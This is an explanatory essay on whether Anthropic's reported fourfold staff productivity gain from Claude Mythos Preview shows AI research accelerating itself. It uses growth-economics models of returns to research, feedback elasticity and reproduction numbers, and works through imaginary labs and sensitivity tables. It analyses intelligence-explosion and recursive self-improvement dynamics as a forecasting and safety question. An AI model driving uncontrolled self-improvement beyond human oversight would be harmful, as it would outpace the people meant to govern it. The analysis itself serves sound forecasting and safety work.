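# Can a single measurement of AI's research speedup show that AI progress is accelerating itself?

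## What does an AI research speedup measure?

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and try out ideas for the next models. Better AI can therefore speed up AI research, and forecasters want to know by how much. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an estimate from its technical staff, who put their productivity gain from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, at about four times.

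The figure of four comes from one paragraph of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document of more than 200 pages on the capabilities and risks of Mythos. Anthropic surveyed technical staff about their productivity gain from Mythos "relative to zero AI assistance", so the figure includes any gain that earlier Claude models already provided. The answers varied widely, and Anthropic summarised them by their geometric mean, which multiplies *n* answers together and takes the *n*th root. This limits the effect of a few very large answers. If four people answered 1.5, 2, 4 and 20, the ordinary average would be 6.9, the median 3 and the geometric mean 3.9.

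The paragraph doesn't give the number of respondents or the wording of the question, though Anthropic later published more about the survey alongside another model, Claude Opus 4.7. A few pages earlier, the card describes a survey of 18 people about the model's strengths and limitations, in which one person thought Mythos could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic does not connect the two surveys.

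Anthropic cited the fourfold figure when arguing that AI had *not* doubled its pace of progress. It wrote that higher productivity on individual tasks does not speed up research by the same factor, because researchers also need computing power to test promising ideas at scale. The company combined the survey result with its own estimate of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, and calculated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. It estimated that a doubling would require a productivity uplift roughly ten times as large as the one staff reported. Anthropic had also followed up several early claims that Mythos had made a major research contribution by itself. It found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first looked, and that in some cases Mythos had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified.

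So one paragraph holds a four and a number below two, and both describe what the same model does for the same company.

### Capability, pace and acceleration

Suppose that at the start of a year, a lab needs 100 units of computing power to train a model with a given capability, meaning what the model can do. By the end of the year, its researchers have found better training methods and need only 50 units to reach the same capability. Algorithmic efficiency, written *A*, is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given capability, so it has doubled. The pace of progress, *g*, is the growth rate of *A*, which here is one doubling a year.

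Now suppose the same lab, with the same people and chips but no AI help, would have gone from 100 units to only about 71 in that year, which is half a doubling. Then AI made the research go twice as fast. The ratio of the speed with AI to the speed without it is the speedup multiplier, *S*.

In the following year the lab might go from 50 units to 25. That is one doubling again, so the pace has not changed, and *S* may well still be two. If the lab instead goes from 50 to 12.5, it has made two doublings in a year, so the pace has risen, which is what acceleration means. Better AI could be the cause, but the lab could also have hired more people or bought more chips.

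Feedback is the loop in which better algorithms make better AI, which adds to the research effort so that the next improvements come sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper by nine economists, defines self-sustaining acceleration as the case in which AI systems are enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. The paper distinguishes this from an intelligence explosion, in which capability goes to infinity in finite time. In a note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, two of the nine explain that they avoided "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some writers apply it to any feedback and others only to feedback strong enough for super-exponential or fully autonomous growth. The two economists prefer to ask how strong the feedback is, and they are least sure about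 the link from more capable models to faster algorithmic progress.

Capability is hard to measure because models soon reach the top score on any one test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks into one number per model. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that places the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks on a common scale, so that two models can be compared even if nobody ran both on the same tests. A model's ECI is its level of capability. The number of points the best models gain per year is the pace of progress, and progress is accelerating if that number rises.

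### Four meanings of "speedup"

Less time on a task is the easiest of the four to picture. METR (2026) tried to measure it using 5,305 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and the researcher compared these estimates with the time people actually spent. The estimated times were about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the actual times. The researcher considers these figures a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

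A good reason to expect such a gap is that people give AI jobs they would never have done by hand. Thomas Kwa (2026), also at METR, lists some from his workplace, including a web interface for long agent runs and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Such a job may be barely worth doing even if AI makes it 20 times faster.

The second meaning of "speedup" is an increase in output per person. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI tools, the median respondent reported a threefold change in speed, while the medians for the change in the *value* of the work were between 1.4 and 2. The answers about speed and value differed by a factor of 1.5 or more. In an earlier Anthropic survey, the amount of AI use also differed from the gain, as employees used Claude in 60% of their work and reported a 50% increase in productivity, or a factor of 1.5.

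All of these are self-reports, and people can mistake a slowdown for a speedup. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, which Kwa cites, open-source developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Kwa attributes part of that error to inexperience with AI, which doesn't apply to Anthropic's staff.

Ryan Greenblatt proposes a cleaner definition in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He compares the company as it is now with one where employees have no AI but can each do *X* hours of work per hour, in meetings and at the whiteboard as well as at the keyboard, without burning out. The uplift is the *X* at which the company would be indifferent between the two. Greenblatt calls this serial labour acceleration. Because the company is judging its total output, quickly producing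 a lot of nearly worthless code barely raises *X*.

He sets this beside other things that "4x more productive" could mean:

- The company might be indifferent between its AI and a staff *X* times as large, with the same mix of skills. This is worth much less than the same people working *X* times as fast, since extra colleagues cannot hurry along steps that have to follow one another.
- Last week's work might have taken *X* times as long without AI. This counts the work people chose to do *because* they had AI.
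- AI might do some share of the work, such as 90% of the lines of code. Greenblatt finds it hard to convert such a share into any of the other measures.

Using his own definition, Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic's speedup was about 1.55x, an estimate he describes as low in both confidence and precision. If he had believed the speedup was truly fourfold, he would have shortened his forecasts radically. He complained that Anthropic didn't make clear which meaning its staff had in mind. That complaint seems fair, because two employees who agree about everything that happened could give very different numbers if one is thinking of last week's tasks and the other of the value of a month's research.

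The remaining two meanings are an increase in the lab's research effort and an increase in the pace of AI progress. Research effort, *R*, combines human researchers, AI labour and computing power for experiments. A lab can multiply its output per person without multiplying *R* by as much, because it still has the same number of chips. The pace of AI progress is tied even less closely to output per person, because part of that progress comes from training models on more computing power, which faster researchers do not directly provide.

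Converting one of these quantities into the next requires an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. In Greenblatt's rough formula, research effort has an elasticity of 0.55 with respect to labour and 0.45 with respect to compute, so 1% more labour with the same compute yields 0.55% more effort. For large changes, the elasticity becomes an exponent, so doubling labour multiplies effort by 2 to the power 0.55, or about 1.46.

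If a researcher spends five hours of a ten-hour job on coding and AI cuts the coding time to zero, the speedup on coding is infinite. The other work still takes five hours, so the whole job goes only twice as fast. If every researcher at the lab gains this much and the chips stay the same, research effort rises to 1.46 times its previous level. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. Only the algorithmic part speeds up, so overall progress is about ⅔ × 1.46 + ⅓ = 1.31 times as fast. The table compares this with a case in which AI makes coding four times as fast.

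| What speeds up | Coding becomes instantaneous | Coding becomes 4× as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the coding itself | no limit | 4× |
| Output per person | 2× | 1.6× |
| Research effort, chips unchanged | 1.46× | 1.29× |
| Pace of AI progress | 1.31× | 1.20× |

The example is harsher than real life in assuming that the five hours of other work are a strict bottleneck, so that nobody can make up for less thinking with more code. Kwa tests this assumption against another Anthropic figure, that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of the working time and the other work were a strict bottleneck, code output could at most have doubled, however fast the AI. So either the two kinds of work can partly substitute for each other, or much of the new code is padding.

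Kwa's main model takes the first view. With half of researchers' time spent on coding, he gives research output an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to code, so eight times as much code yields √8, or 2.83, times the output per researcher. The result changes little across a broad range of assumptions about how easily coding and other work can substitute for each other. It falls considerably if AI simply writes longer code. Using a shaky estimate from METR's 2025 trial that AI-assisted work had 1.83 times as many lines, and allowing for AI helping less with high-stakes code, he gets a range of 1.84 to 2.08. His central estimate is about 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. By Greenblatt's formula, even 2.83 times the output would make AI research only about 1.77 times as fast.

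Kwa, Greenblatt and Anthropic all treat compute as a constraint on progress, but Anthropic seems to think it a much stronger one. If staff productivity must rise about 40 times before overall progress doubles, the implied elasticity of progress to staff productivity is ln 2 / ln 40, or roughly 0.19, and the reported gain of four times makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. With Greenblatt's constants, progress doubles when productivity rises about 5.3 times, which gives an average elasticity of about 0.42. Greenblatt was very sceptical of Anthropic's number, but he allowed that the survey may have mostly captured a mood, with no clear relation to any particular kind of uplift. In that case, 40 on the survey's scale need not mean that people work 40 times as fast.

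### Compared with what?

A speedup also needs a baseline, and writers on AI use two. The first is the pace of today's research without the AI, with the same people, chips and open problems. The multiplier *S* uses this baseline, and Anthropic's survey question used a version of it. The second is the historical trend, the pace of research in earlier years. It is easier to observe, but everything else that has changed at the lab since then also affects the comparison.

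The speedup from AI can be smaller or larger than the change in a lab's pace relative to its trend. Suppose the lab in the earlier example made one doubling of efficiency last year. This year, after a large purchase of chips, it makes 1.5 doublings, and it would have made 1.25 without AI. Its pace is 1.5 times the trend, but the speedup from AI is 1.2. Now suppose instead that the easy improvements have run out, and without AI the lab would have made only half a doubling this year. With AI it makes one, so the speedup is two even though its pace hasn't changed from last year.

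Anthropic is interested in "AI-attributable acceleration", the model's own contribution, as distinct from a lab's aggregate pace, which also depends on headcount, tooling and compute. But it tracks the aggregate pace too. It fits two straight lines to the scores of its successive models on an in-house version of the ECI and divides the later slope by the earlier one. For Mythos, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the first line ends. Anthropic uses this measurement mainly to rule out AI-driven acceleration, reasoning that if the trend shows no acceleration, AI is not driving one. That is sound as a statement about the trend, but a straight line cannot rule out a large *S*, as the example of the lab that has run out of easy improvements shows.

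The slope and the survey also concern different models. Any AI contribution to the progress leading up to Mythos came from its predecessors, while the staff were describing help from Mythos itself, whose effects would show up only in later models. Greenblatt adds that this is less reassuring than Anthropic seemed to think, because if weaker models had sped up the work a great deal, stronger ones should speed it up even more.

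Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at "dramatic acceleration", for example a doubling of the pace of AI progress through the automation of AI research. The phrase "2× acceleration" in the system card is easy to misread; it refers to a pace twice as high, not one that keeps rising. Anthropic chose the threshold to catch a feedback loop in its early stages, but a lab whose pace doubled once because of AI and then stayed level for years would also meet it.

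## Why can the same speedup belong to three different futures?

A lab whose pace has just doubled because of AI has a speedup multiplier of two, but it could then slip back towards its old pace, stay at the new one, or keep speeding up. The outcome depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find and how much each improvement in AI adds to the effort behind the next one.

### The law of research progress

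Most of the recent models of AI research borrow a law from growth economics. Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this. He proposed a version in which research still drives growth, but the long-run growth rate depends only on things economists usually take as given, including population growth.

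With algorithmic efficiency *A* as the technology and research effort *R* as the input, the law reads:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

The left side is the amount of new progress per unit of time, and δ is a constant that sets the units. The other two constants are elasticities:

- λ (lambda) is the percentage rise in new progress from 1% more research effort at the same moment. It is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the stepping-on-toes effect.
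- β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. When efficiency is 1% higher, the same effort yields a pace that is β% lower. Ord calls this the fishing-out effect.

AI research has already used up some easy gains that a lab can make only once. Tadepalli (2026) gives two examples in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

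Dividing the law by *A* gives the pace of progress, *g* = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β). Taking logarithms and asking how each part changes over time gives the equation that matters most here:

d(log *g*)/d*t* = λ × (growth rate of *R*) − β × *g*

The left side is the proportional rate at which the pace changes, so a positive value means acceleration. Growing effort raises the pace, while progress lowers it by using up ideas, and this slowing effect is stronger the faster the lab goes. A lab that suddenly doubles its pace also uses up the easier improvements twice as fast, so it will slow down again unless its effort now grows faster too.

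The pace is steady when the two terms cancel, which happens when *g* equals *r* times the growth rate of effort, where *r* = λ/β is the returns to research. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) applies the same relation to whole economies, where long-run growth is the degree of increasing returns times the growth rate of research effort. If *r* is one, a lab that triples its research effort every year also triples its efficiency every year. If *r* is one half, the lab must multiply its effort by nine every year to triple its efficiency.

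We can also interpret *r* without assuming a steady pace. Tadepalli integrates the law over time and finds that *A*^β grows with the accumulated total of past research, after allowing for duplication. So *r* is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. When λ = β = 1, each unit of effort adds the same absolute amount to *A*. That amount is a shrinking percentage of a growing total, so constant effort gives a falling pace.

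### Where AI enters

The equation does not yet include where the effort comes from. Part of it comes from outside the loop, as the lab hires people and buys chips. The rest comes from AI and depends on *A*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives one elasticity to the link from algorithms to capability and another to the link from capability to research effort. Their product is the feedback elasticity θ (theta), the percentage rise in effort from a 1% increase in efficiency.

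The growth rate of effort is then the growth rate of the outside inputs plus θ × *g*. Putting this into the equation for the pace gives:

d(log *g*)/d*t* = λ × (growth rate of outside inputs) + β × (*r*θ − 1) × *g*

If outside inputs are held fixed, the middle term vanishes, and whether the loop can sustain an acceleration alone depends on the sign of *r*θ − 1. If *r*θ is below one, the models keep improving, but more and more slowly. If it is exactly one, the pace is constant. If it exceeds one, each improvement brings the next one sooner. This is because one doubling of cumulative research produces *r* doublings of efficiency, which produce *r*θ doublings of effort, so effort grows proportionally faster than cumulative research only when *r*θ is above one.

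Other papers write this condition differently, which can make their numbers look more comparable than they are. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask only whether *r* exceeds one. They consider a future in which AI does all the research, and they assume that the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software quality. That amounts to setting θ to one, so their condition is the same as the one above. For a lab where people still do much of the work, we can't tell whether an *r* above one meets the condition without also measuring θ. Tadepalli's returns already include the feedback, and Ord uses *r* for another quantity, the exponent on *A* once AI labour is in the equation.

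*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also allows the elasticities to change as AI improves, so a lab can meet the condition this year and fail it the next. The paper calls such an episode a growth spurt.

### Three laboratories that all report "2×"

The following example of three imaginary labs comes from none of the papers above, and uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. In all three, λ and β are one, so *r* is also one. Human and compute inputs triple every year, and until today efficiency has also tripled every year, with no help from AI. Today a new model doubles research effort in each lab. Since λ is one, research also goes twice as fast, and each lab truthfully reports a speedup multiplier of two.

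The labs differ only in θ, which measures how strongly research effort responds to further gains in efficiency. It is 0 in the lab with no feedback, 0.5 with weak feedback and 1.25 with strong feedback. If we set efficiency, *A*, to 1 today, the multiplier from now on is *S* = 2 × *A*^θ. The table gives every pace as a multiple of the old pace.

| | No feedback (θ = 0) | Weak feedback (θ = 0.5) | Strong feedback (θ = 1.25) |
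|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier today | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pace today | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Multiplier after six months | 2 | 3.5 | 19.5 |
| Pace after six months | 1.4 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| Multiplier after one year | 2 | 6 | formula diverges |
| Pace after one year | 1.2 | 2.0 | formula diverges |
| Pace after one year if outside inputs stop growing today | 0.63 | 0.95 | 4.4 |

Without the new model, the no-feedback lab's efficiency would have gone from 1 to 3 over the coming year, a gain of 2. With the model, twice the effort yields twice the gain, so efficiency reaches 5. At the end of the year, the lab adds improvements at twice the absolute rate of its old schedule, but to a total of 5 instead of 3. Its pace of proportional growth is therefore 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 times the old one, and this ratio keeps falling towards 1. The lab ends up permanently about seven and a half months ahead of its old schedule.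 Its multiplier is two throughout, since switching off the AI at any moment would halve the speed of research.

The weak-feedback lab settles at exactly twice the old pace. Tripling in a year is a continuous growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1. Outside inputs add ln 3 to the growth rate of effort, and feedback adds 0.5 × 2 ln 3, which is also ln 3. Their sum, 2 ln 3, equals the brake. Efficiency now rises ninefold a year. The multiplier triples each year, from 2 to 6 to 18, even though progress does not accelerate after the initial jump.

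This lab depends on its hiring and chip purchases. If both stopped growing today, the multiplier would still rise from 2 to 4.2 within a year, while the pace would fall by more than half, to slightly below where it was before the new model arrived. Anyone who tracked only the multiplier would think progress was speeding up.

The line is also flat partly because of where the lab happened to start. With a θ of 0.5 and inputs that triple yearly, the pace always moves towards twice the old one. If the new model had raised the multiplier to only 1.5, the pace would have risen from 1.5 to 1.8 times the old pace over the following year. That acceleration would be real and partly due to AI feedback, but it would not be self-sustaining.

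In the strong-feedback lab, effort at first grows at ln 3 + 1.25 × 2 ln 3 = 3.5 ln 3, well above the brake of 2 ln 3, so the pace rises and strengthens the feedback further. Solving the equation gives a pace of 4 × 3^*t* / (3 − 3^*t*) times the old one after *t* years. This multiple is 2 at the start and about 5.5 at six months, and the formula diverges at one year, when the denominator reaches zero. Unlike the other labs, this one keeps accelerating if its outside inputs stop growing, although the formula then takes about 22 months to diverge.

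Today's report of "2×" doesn't distinguish these labs, because the multiplier is the height of a curve at one point and θ depends on the curve's slope.

### What a diverging formula means

An infinite pace after twelve months is a mistake in the model if taken literally, but it follows from ordinary mathematics. With outside inputs frozen, the strong-feedback lab's pace rises by a factor of 2^0.25, or 1.19, each time efficiency doubles, so each doubling takes 84% as long as the one before. The first doubling takes about three and a half months, and an infinite series of doublings, each shorter than the last, adds up to 22 months.

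No lab could follow the formula to the end. It would put the strong-feedback lab at 1,000 times today's efficiency after ten and a half months, and at a million times about five weeks later. Chan and colleagues point out that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that hardware can only run so fast. They add that economists have checked such models against growth of a few percent a year, which is far slower than the growth in question here. They also note that *r* must eventually fall below one as AI approaches physical limits. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. He also shows that a feedback loop cannot produce one if every round takes the same amount of time, however large the gain per round.

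The divergence also depends on the exact form of the equation. If d*A*/d*t* is proportional to a power of *A* greater than one, *A* has a vertical asymptote, a date by which it exceeds every finite level. In Ord's counterexample, d*A*/d*t* = *A* × log *A*, *A* still grows faster than any exponential but there is no such date. He finds this form plausible if, for example, each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of AI researchers.

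So the date shouldn't be read as a forecast. It is also very sensitive to θ. If θ is 1.05 instead of 1.25, the strong-feedback lab's formula diverges after 2.2 years, and if θ is exactly 1, it never does. Whatever the date, the pace rises without any growth in outside inputs for as long as the constants hold. Ord also points out that a model of this kind can fit well over only a short time and still cover a very large range of capabilities, because so much of the growth happens in that time. A lab could go far beyond today's AI before the formula broke down, or the constants could change next month.

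### Why baseline speed drops out

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a similar threshold by another route. He asks what becomes of a small head start. In epidemiology, the reproduction number is the average number of people whom one infected person infects, and an outbreak grows if it exceeds one. Burtsev defines a counterpart for AI research:

reproduction number = χ × *a* / σ

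Here *a* is the recursive gain, or how much an improvement in AI could raise research productivity if nothing limited it. The factor χ (chi), between zero and one, is the share of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, integration and training. The denominator σ (sigma) is the hardening of the research frontier, or the rate at which further improvement gets more difficult as capability rises.

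Suppose a lab is 1% more capable than it would otherwise have been. Its remaining problems are harder, which lowers its pace by σ percent. Its AI is also better, which raises its pace by χ*a* percent. The lab's 1% lead grows if the gain in pace is larger than the loss, and shrinks if the gain is smaller.

A lab with twice the baseline speed, perhaps because it has more people and chips, uses up the easier problems twice as fast and collects the benefits of better AI twice as fast. In Burtsev's equation for the head start, speed multiplies both the hardening term and the feedback term, so it cancels from their ratio. Speed therefore affects how quickly a head start grows or shrinks, but not which happens. The delay before an improvement leads to better research doesn't move the threshold between the two either, though it limits how fast a head start can grow.

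Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, as the fall in the cost of a fixed set of research tasks. If we replace that measure with algorithmic efficiency and assume constant elasticities, σ becomes β and χ*a* becomes λθ. The reproduction number is then *r*θ, which is 0, 0.5 and 1.25 in the three laboratories. If the strong-feedback lab doubled its people and chips once and then held them fixed, its divergence would come at 11 months instead of 22. The same change would speed up the weak-feedback lab for a while but leave it below the threshold. The pace of progress is therefore weak evidence about whether acceleration is self-sustaining.

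The result depends on how Burtsev builds his minimal model. He writes the pace as a product of baseline productivity, the difficulty of the frontier and a feedback factor, which affect one another only through capability. Real research may not separate this way. In Tadepalli's model, humans and AI do different tasks that complement each other, so a shortage of one limits the value of the other. If every result needs a human step and then an AI step of equal length, making the AI step 1% faster raises output by about 0.5%. If the lab then hires enough people to make the human step four times as fast, the AI step accounts for 80% of the time, and the same improvement raises output by about 0.8%. With an *r* of 1.5, and AI that speeds up in proportion to efficiency, hiring alone would take *r*θ from 0.75 to 1.2.

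That effect is temporary. As the AI step gets faster, the human step becomes the bottleneck again, unless AI also learns to do more of the human tasks. Tadepalli assumes that the share of tasks left to humans keeps shrinking. In his model, the long-run condition doesn't depend on the size of the workforce, though workforce size can still matter in the years before then.

Burtsev himself notes that χ may depend on scale, since human review, experiments and secure computing can all become bottlenecks when a lab produces more. Extra compute could have the opposite effect by letting more AI-generated ideas reach the next model. In either case, baseline resources would affect the reproduction number after all.

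Burtsev's threshold also applies only to small changes around a lab's present course, over a period in which the coefficients stay nearly constant. He then adds a fixed limit to what a research paradigm can achieve. As the lab approaches that limit, further progress gets harder without bound and the reproduction number falls towards zero. In one simulation, the number rises modestly above one and drops back well before the model reaches its marker for human-level AI, yet the lab reaches that marker in about 13 years instead of 24. In another, the number stays below one throughout, and feedback still shortens the time by nearly three years. Burtsev chose these parameters for illustration, and no direct estimates of them exist, but the runs show that feedback below the threshold can bring large changes forward and that crossing the threshold need not look dramatic.

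The minimal model has only one lab. Burtsev's extended version lets improvements spread between labs through publications, shared tools and people who change jobs. Suppose two labs each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own work, and each gets another 0.5 from the other's work. Neither lab could sustain the process alone, because 0.6 is below the threshold. Together their number is 1.1, so an improvement in either lab leads to larger ones across the pair.

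## Which assumptions about returns turn one figure into a verdict?

Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration depends on *r*θ, and a speedup multiplier measures neither *r* nor θ. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, nine economists nevertheless use Anthropic's fourfold figure to conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, although it appears to be getting stronger. They present the calculation as very rough, but it is short enough that we can change one assumption at a time and see how the answer changes.

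### The three terms

With θ written out as its two elasticities, the condition *r*θ > 1 has three terms:

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The last term is the easiest to measure. The economists assume that algorithmic efficiency and training compute affect capability only through their product, so doubling either one raises capability by the same amount. They can therefore estimate the response to efficiency from the relation between training compute and ECI scores across many models. In Epoch AI's data, each doubling of compute goes with about 4.5 more ECI points, or 6.5 points per unit of natural logarithm. Because the paper treats the ECI as the logarithm of capability, 6.5 is the elasticity. Measuring capability in another unit would change this term and the middle one by factors that cancel out.

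The economists calculate the returns to research, *r*, by assuming that progress has been steady and dividing its pace by the growth rate of research effort. For the pace, they use an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. The growth of effort is a weighted average over researchers, compute for experiments, and inference compute, which runs the trained models that help with research. Each input's weight is its share of research spending, because a lab that minimises its costs spends more on the inputs that its research responds to most. Staff at the leading labs has grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The economists round both to a tripling and leave out the growth of inference compute, so effort also triples each year and *r* is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

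The paper finds almost no evidence on the remaining term, the response of research effort to capability, so it calculates how large that response would have to be for the product to exceed one. With *r* at 1 and the last term at 6.5, each ECI point would have to add more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research more than about 15% more productive.

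They compare this with the change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point added ln 4 / 16, or about 9%. Multiplying by 6.5 gives a θ of about 0.56. With *r* at 1, *r*θ is also 0.56, which puts Anthropic close to the imaginary lab with weak feedback.

### The hidden starting point

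Anthropic's staff gave only one of the two numbers needed to calculate a slope. The other is the multiplier at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. The calculation sets it to 1, which means assuming that AI gave Anthropic's engineers no gain at that time.

The economists justify this by saying that estimates at the time varied and didn't conclusively show a gain. Their main example is METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed developers down by about a fifth. METR randomised when the developers could use AI, so the result doesn't depend on their impressions of their own speed. But the trial studied open-source developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic's staff may already have been getting more out of Claude.

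The trial is out of date as a description of AI tools. METR's coding transcripts and survey from 2026 both point to gains, though neither is a comparable trial. If we replace Anthropic's fourfold gain with the survey's 1.4- to 2-fold range for the value of people's work, each ECI point adds only 2 to 4%, and θ falls to between 0.14 and 0.28.

The starting and end points also come from different methods, since the first relies on a trial and the second on self-reports. If Anthropic's staff in early 2025 would have claimed the same 20% gain that METR's developers wrongly reported, then self-reported productivity rose from 1.2 to 4 times its normal level, and θ is 0.49. If AI was really slowing Anthropic's staff down as much as it slowed METR's developers, and the fourfold figure is accurate, θ is 0.64. With *r* at 1, no plausible starting level changes the verdict, because a fourfold gain in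 2026 would meet the condition only if AI had cut productivity to about a third of its normal level in 2025.

The timing of the gain matters much more. The 9% is an average over 16 points, but the condition for acceleration today depends on the most recent ones. Suppose the multiplier stayed at one for the first seven points and then rose to four over the last nine. Each of those nine points would have added about 15%, which is the threshold. Or suppose the gain per point started at zero and grew evenly. It would have reached 17% by the end, twice the average, and the condition would hold.

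The economists think these elasticities are probably increasing, and note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They state their negative result for the period as a whole, so it does not rule out that the latest models have crossed the threshold.

The calculation also combines figures for two different models. The 16 points are counted up to Opus 4.8, while the fourfold gain was for Mythos Preview. If Mythos scored two points higher than Opus 4.8, θ would be 0.50, and if it scored two points lower, θ would be 0.64. That error is small compared with the uncertainty about when the gain came.

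### Productivity standing in for research effort

The calculation also treats a fourfold gain in staff productivity as a fourfold rise in research effort, which makes acceleration look more likely than it should. Under Greenblatt's rough formula, four times the labour with the same chips gives only 2.1 times the effort. θ then falls to 0.31, and the condition holds only if *r* is above 3.2. Greenblatt's own guess is a 1.55-fold gain in labour, which makes θ about 0.1.

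The economists acknowledge that the gain in research output tends to be smaller than the gain on human tasks, and that fourfold is very likely an overestimate. They use it as an upper bound, arguing that even a generous reading of the survey falls short of the threshold. That would settle the matter if the other terms were right.

But at least one omission works in the opposite direction. In the calibration, *A* is training efficiency. Labs also learn to run trained models more efficiently, which gives them more AI labour from the same chips. The paper adds this second feedback loop in an appendix and shows that it can raise the total above the threshold when the main loop falls short. The economists suspect the extra loop is weak at present.

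### How high are the returns?

With *r* at 1, staff productivity would have had to rise by a factor of e^(16/6.5), or 11.7, over the 16 points. The required factor falls quickly as *r* rises, because *r* divides the exponent. The table below is a sensitivity check on the paper's calculation that changes only *r*, keeping the slope at 6.5 and the starting multiplier at one.

| Returns to research (*r*) | Gain in effort needed per ECI point | Multiplier needed after 16 points | *r*θ with a fourfold gain |
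|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% | 21.7 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 15% | 11.7 | 0.56 |
| 1.2 | 13% | 7.8 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 5.2 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 8% | 3.4 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.9 | 2.25 |

A fourfold gain passes only if *r* exceeds about 1.8. The same survey answer therefore supports opposite verdicts depending on the value of *r*, which the survey doesn't measure.

Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1.8. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates it for several kinds of software. For most of them, the paper has only an average rate of improvement over some years, and it measures effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. It starts from a very wide range of possible values for *r* and narrows that range with this one observation. The median for computer vision is 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. For the amount of data that reinforcement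 learning needs, the median is 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7). The estimates are 3.5 for solvers for logic problems and 1.1 for linear programming.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) argues that *r* is probably above one, based partly on the same computer vision result. Tadepalli lists the report's overall range as 1 to 4, along with a central estimate of 1.2 from Davidson and Houlden and one of 1.89 for language models, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21. His own estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

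Forethought, like Chan and colleagues, compares *r* with one because it assumes full automation. With a θ of 0.56, an *r* of 1.4 isn't enough. Chan and colleagues call the existing evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but think it suggests that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Their view is compatible with the economists' negative result, which applies to 2025 and 2026.

### How fast is algorithmic progress?

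Much of the disagreement about *r* comes from its numerator. Besides the tripling, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold progress a year for all the methods that go into a model. Gundlach and colleagues found that progress in pretraining alone, the first and largest stage of training, was about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the leading models. If effort triples every year, these rates put *r* between 0.37 and 2.1. Progress would have to be about sevenfold a year for Anthropic's fourfold gain to pass.

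We can't simply swap in the tenfold rate, because compute growth, algorithmic progress and the slope must together match the observed rise in ECI. With training compute growing four- to fivefold a year, tenfold algorithmic progress and a slope of 6.5 imply a gain of 24 or 25 ECI points a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 and Opus 4.8 no earlier than April 2026, so Claude gained at most about 14 points a year. If Anthropic's training compute followed the general trend, the slope that fits tenfold progress is about 3.6, and *r*θ is 0.65 instead of 1.2. Threefold progress also implies too large a gain, though by less, and the same correction lowers its *r*θ from 0.56 to 0.46. On this check, faster algorithmic progress alone would not overturn the verdict. An *r* of two would threaten it more if the reason were that effort had grown more slowly than the economists assume.

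In Tadepalli's calculation, whether AI progress keeps accelerating depends heavily on the rate of efficiency gains. He doesn't use a speedup survey. Instead, he uses growth in the number of researchers, in efficiency and in the length of tasks that AI can complete to estimate whether AI labour becomes cheap enough, and able to do enough of the research, for progress to keep accelerating with fixed staff and compute. This happened in 49% of 200,000 simulated draws from the plausible ranges, though he warns against reading that figure as a probability. It never happened among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency gains, but it happened 85% of the time among the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency gains would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all his other inputs together.

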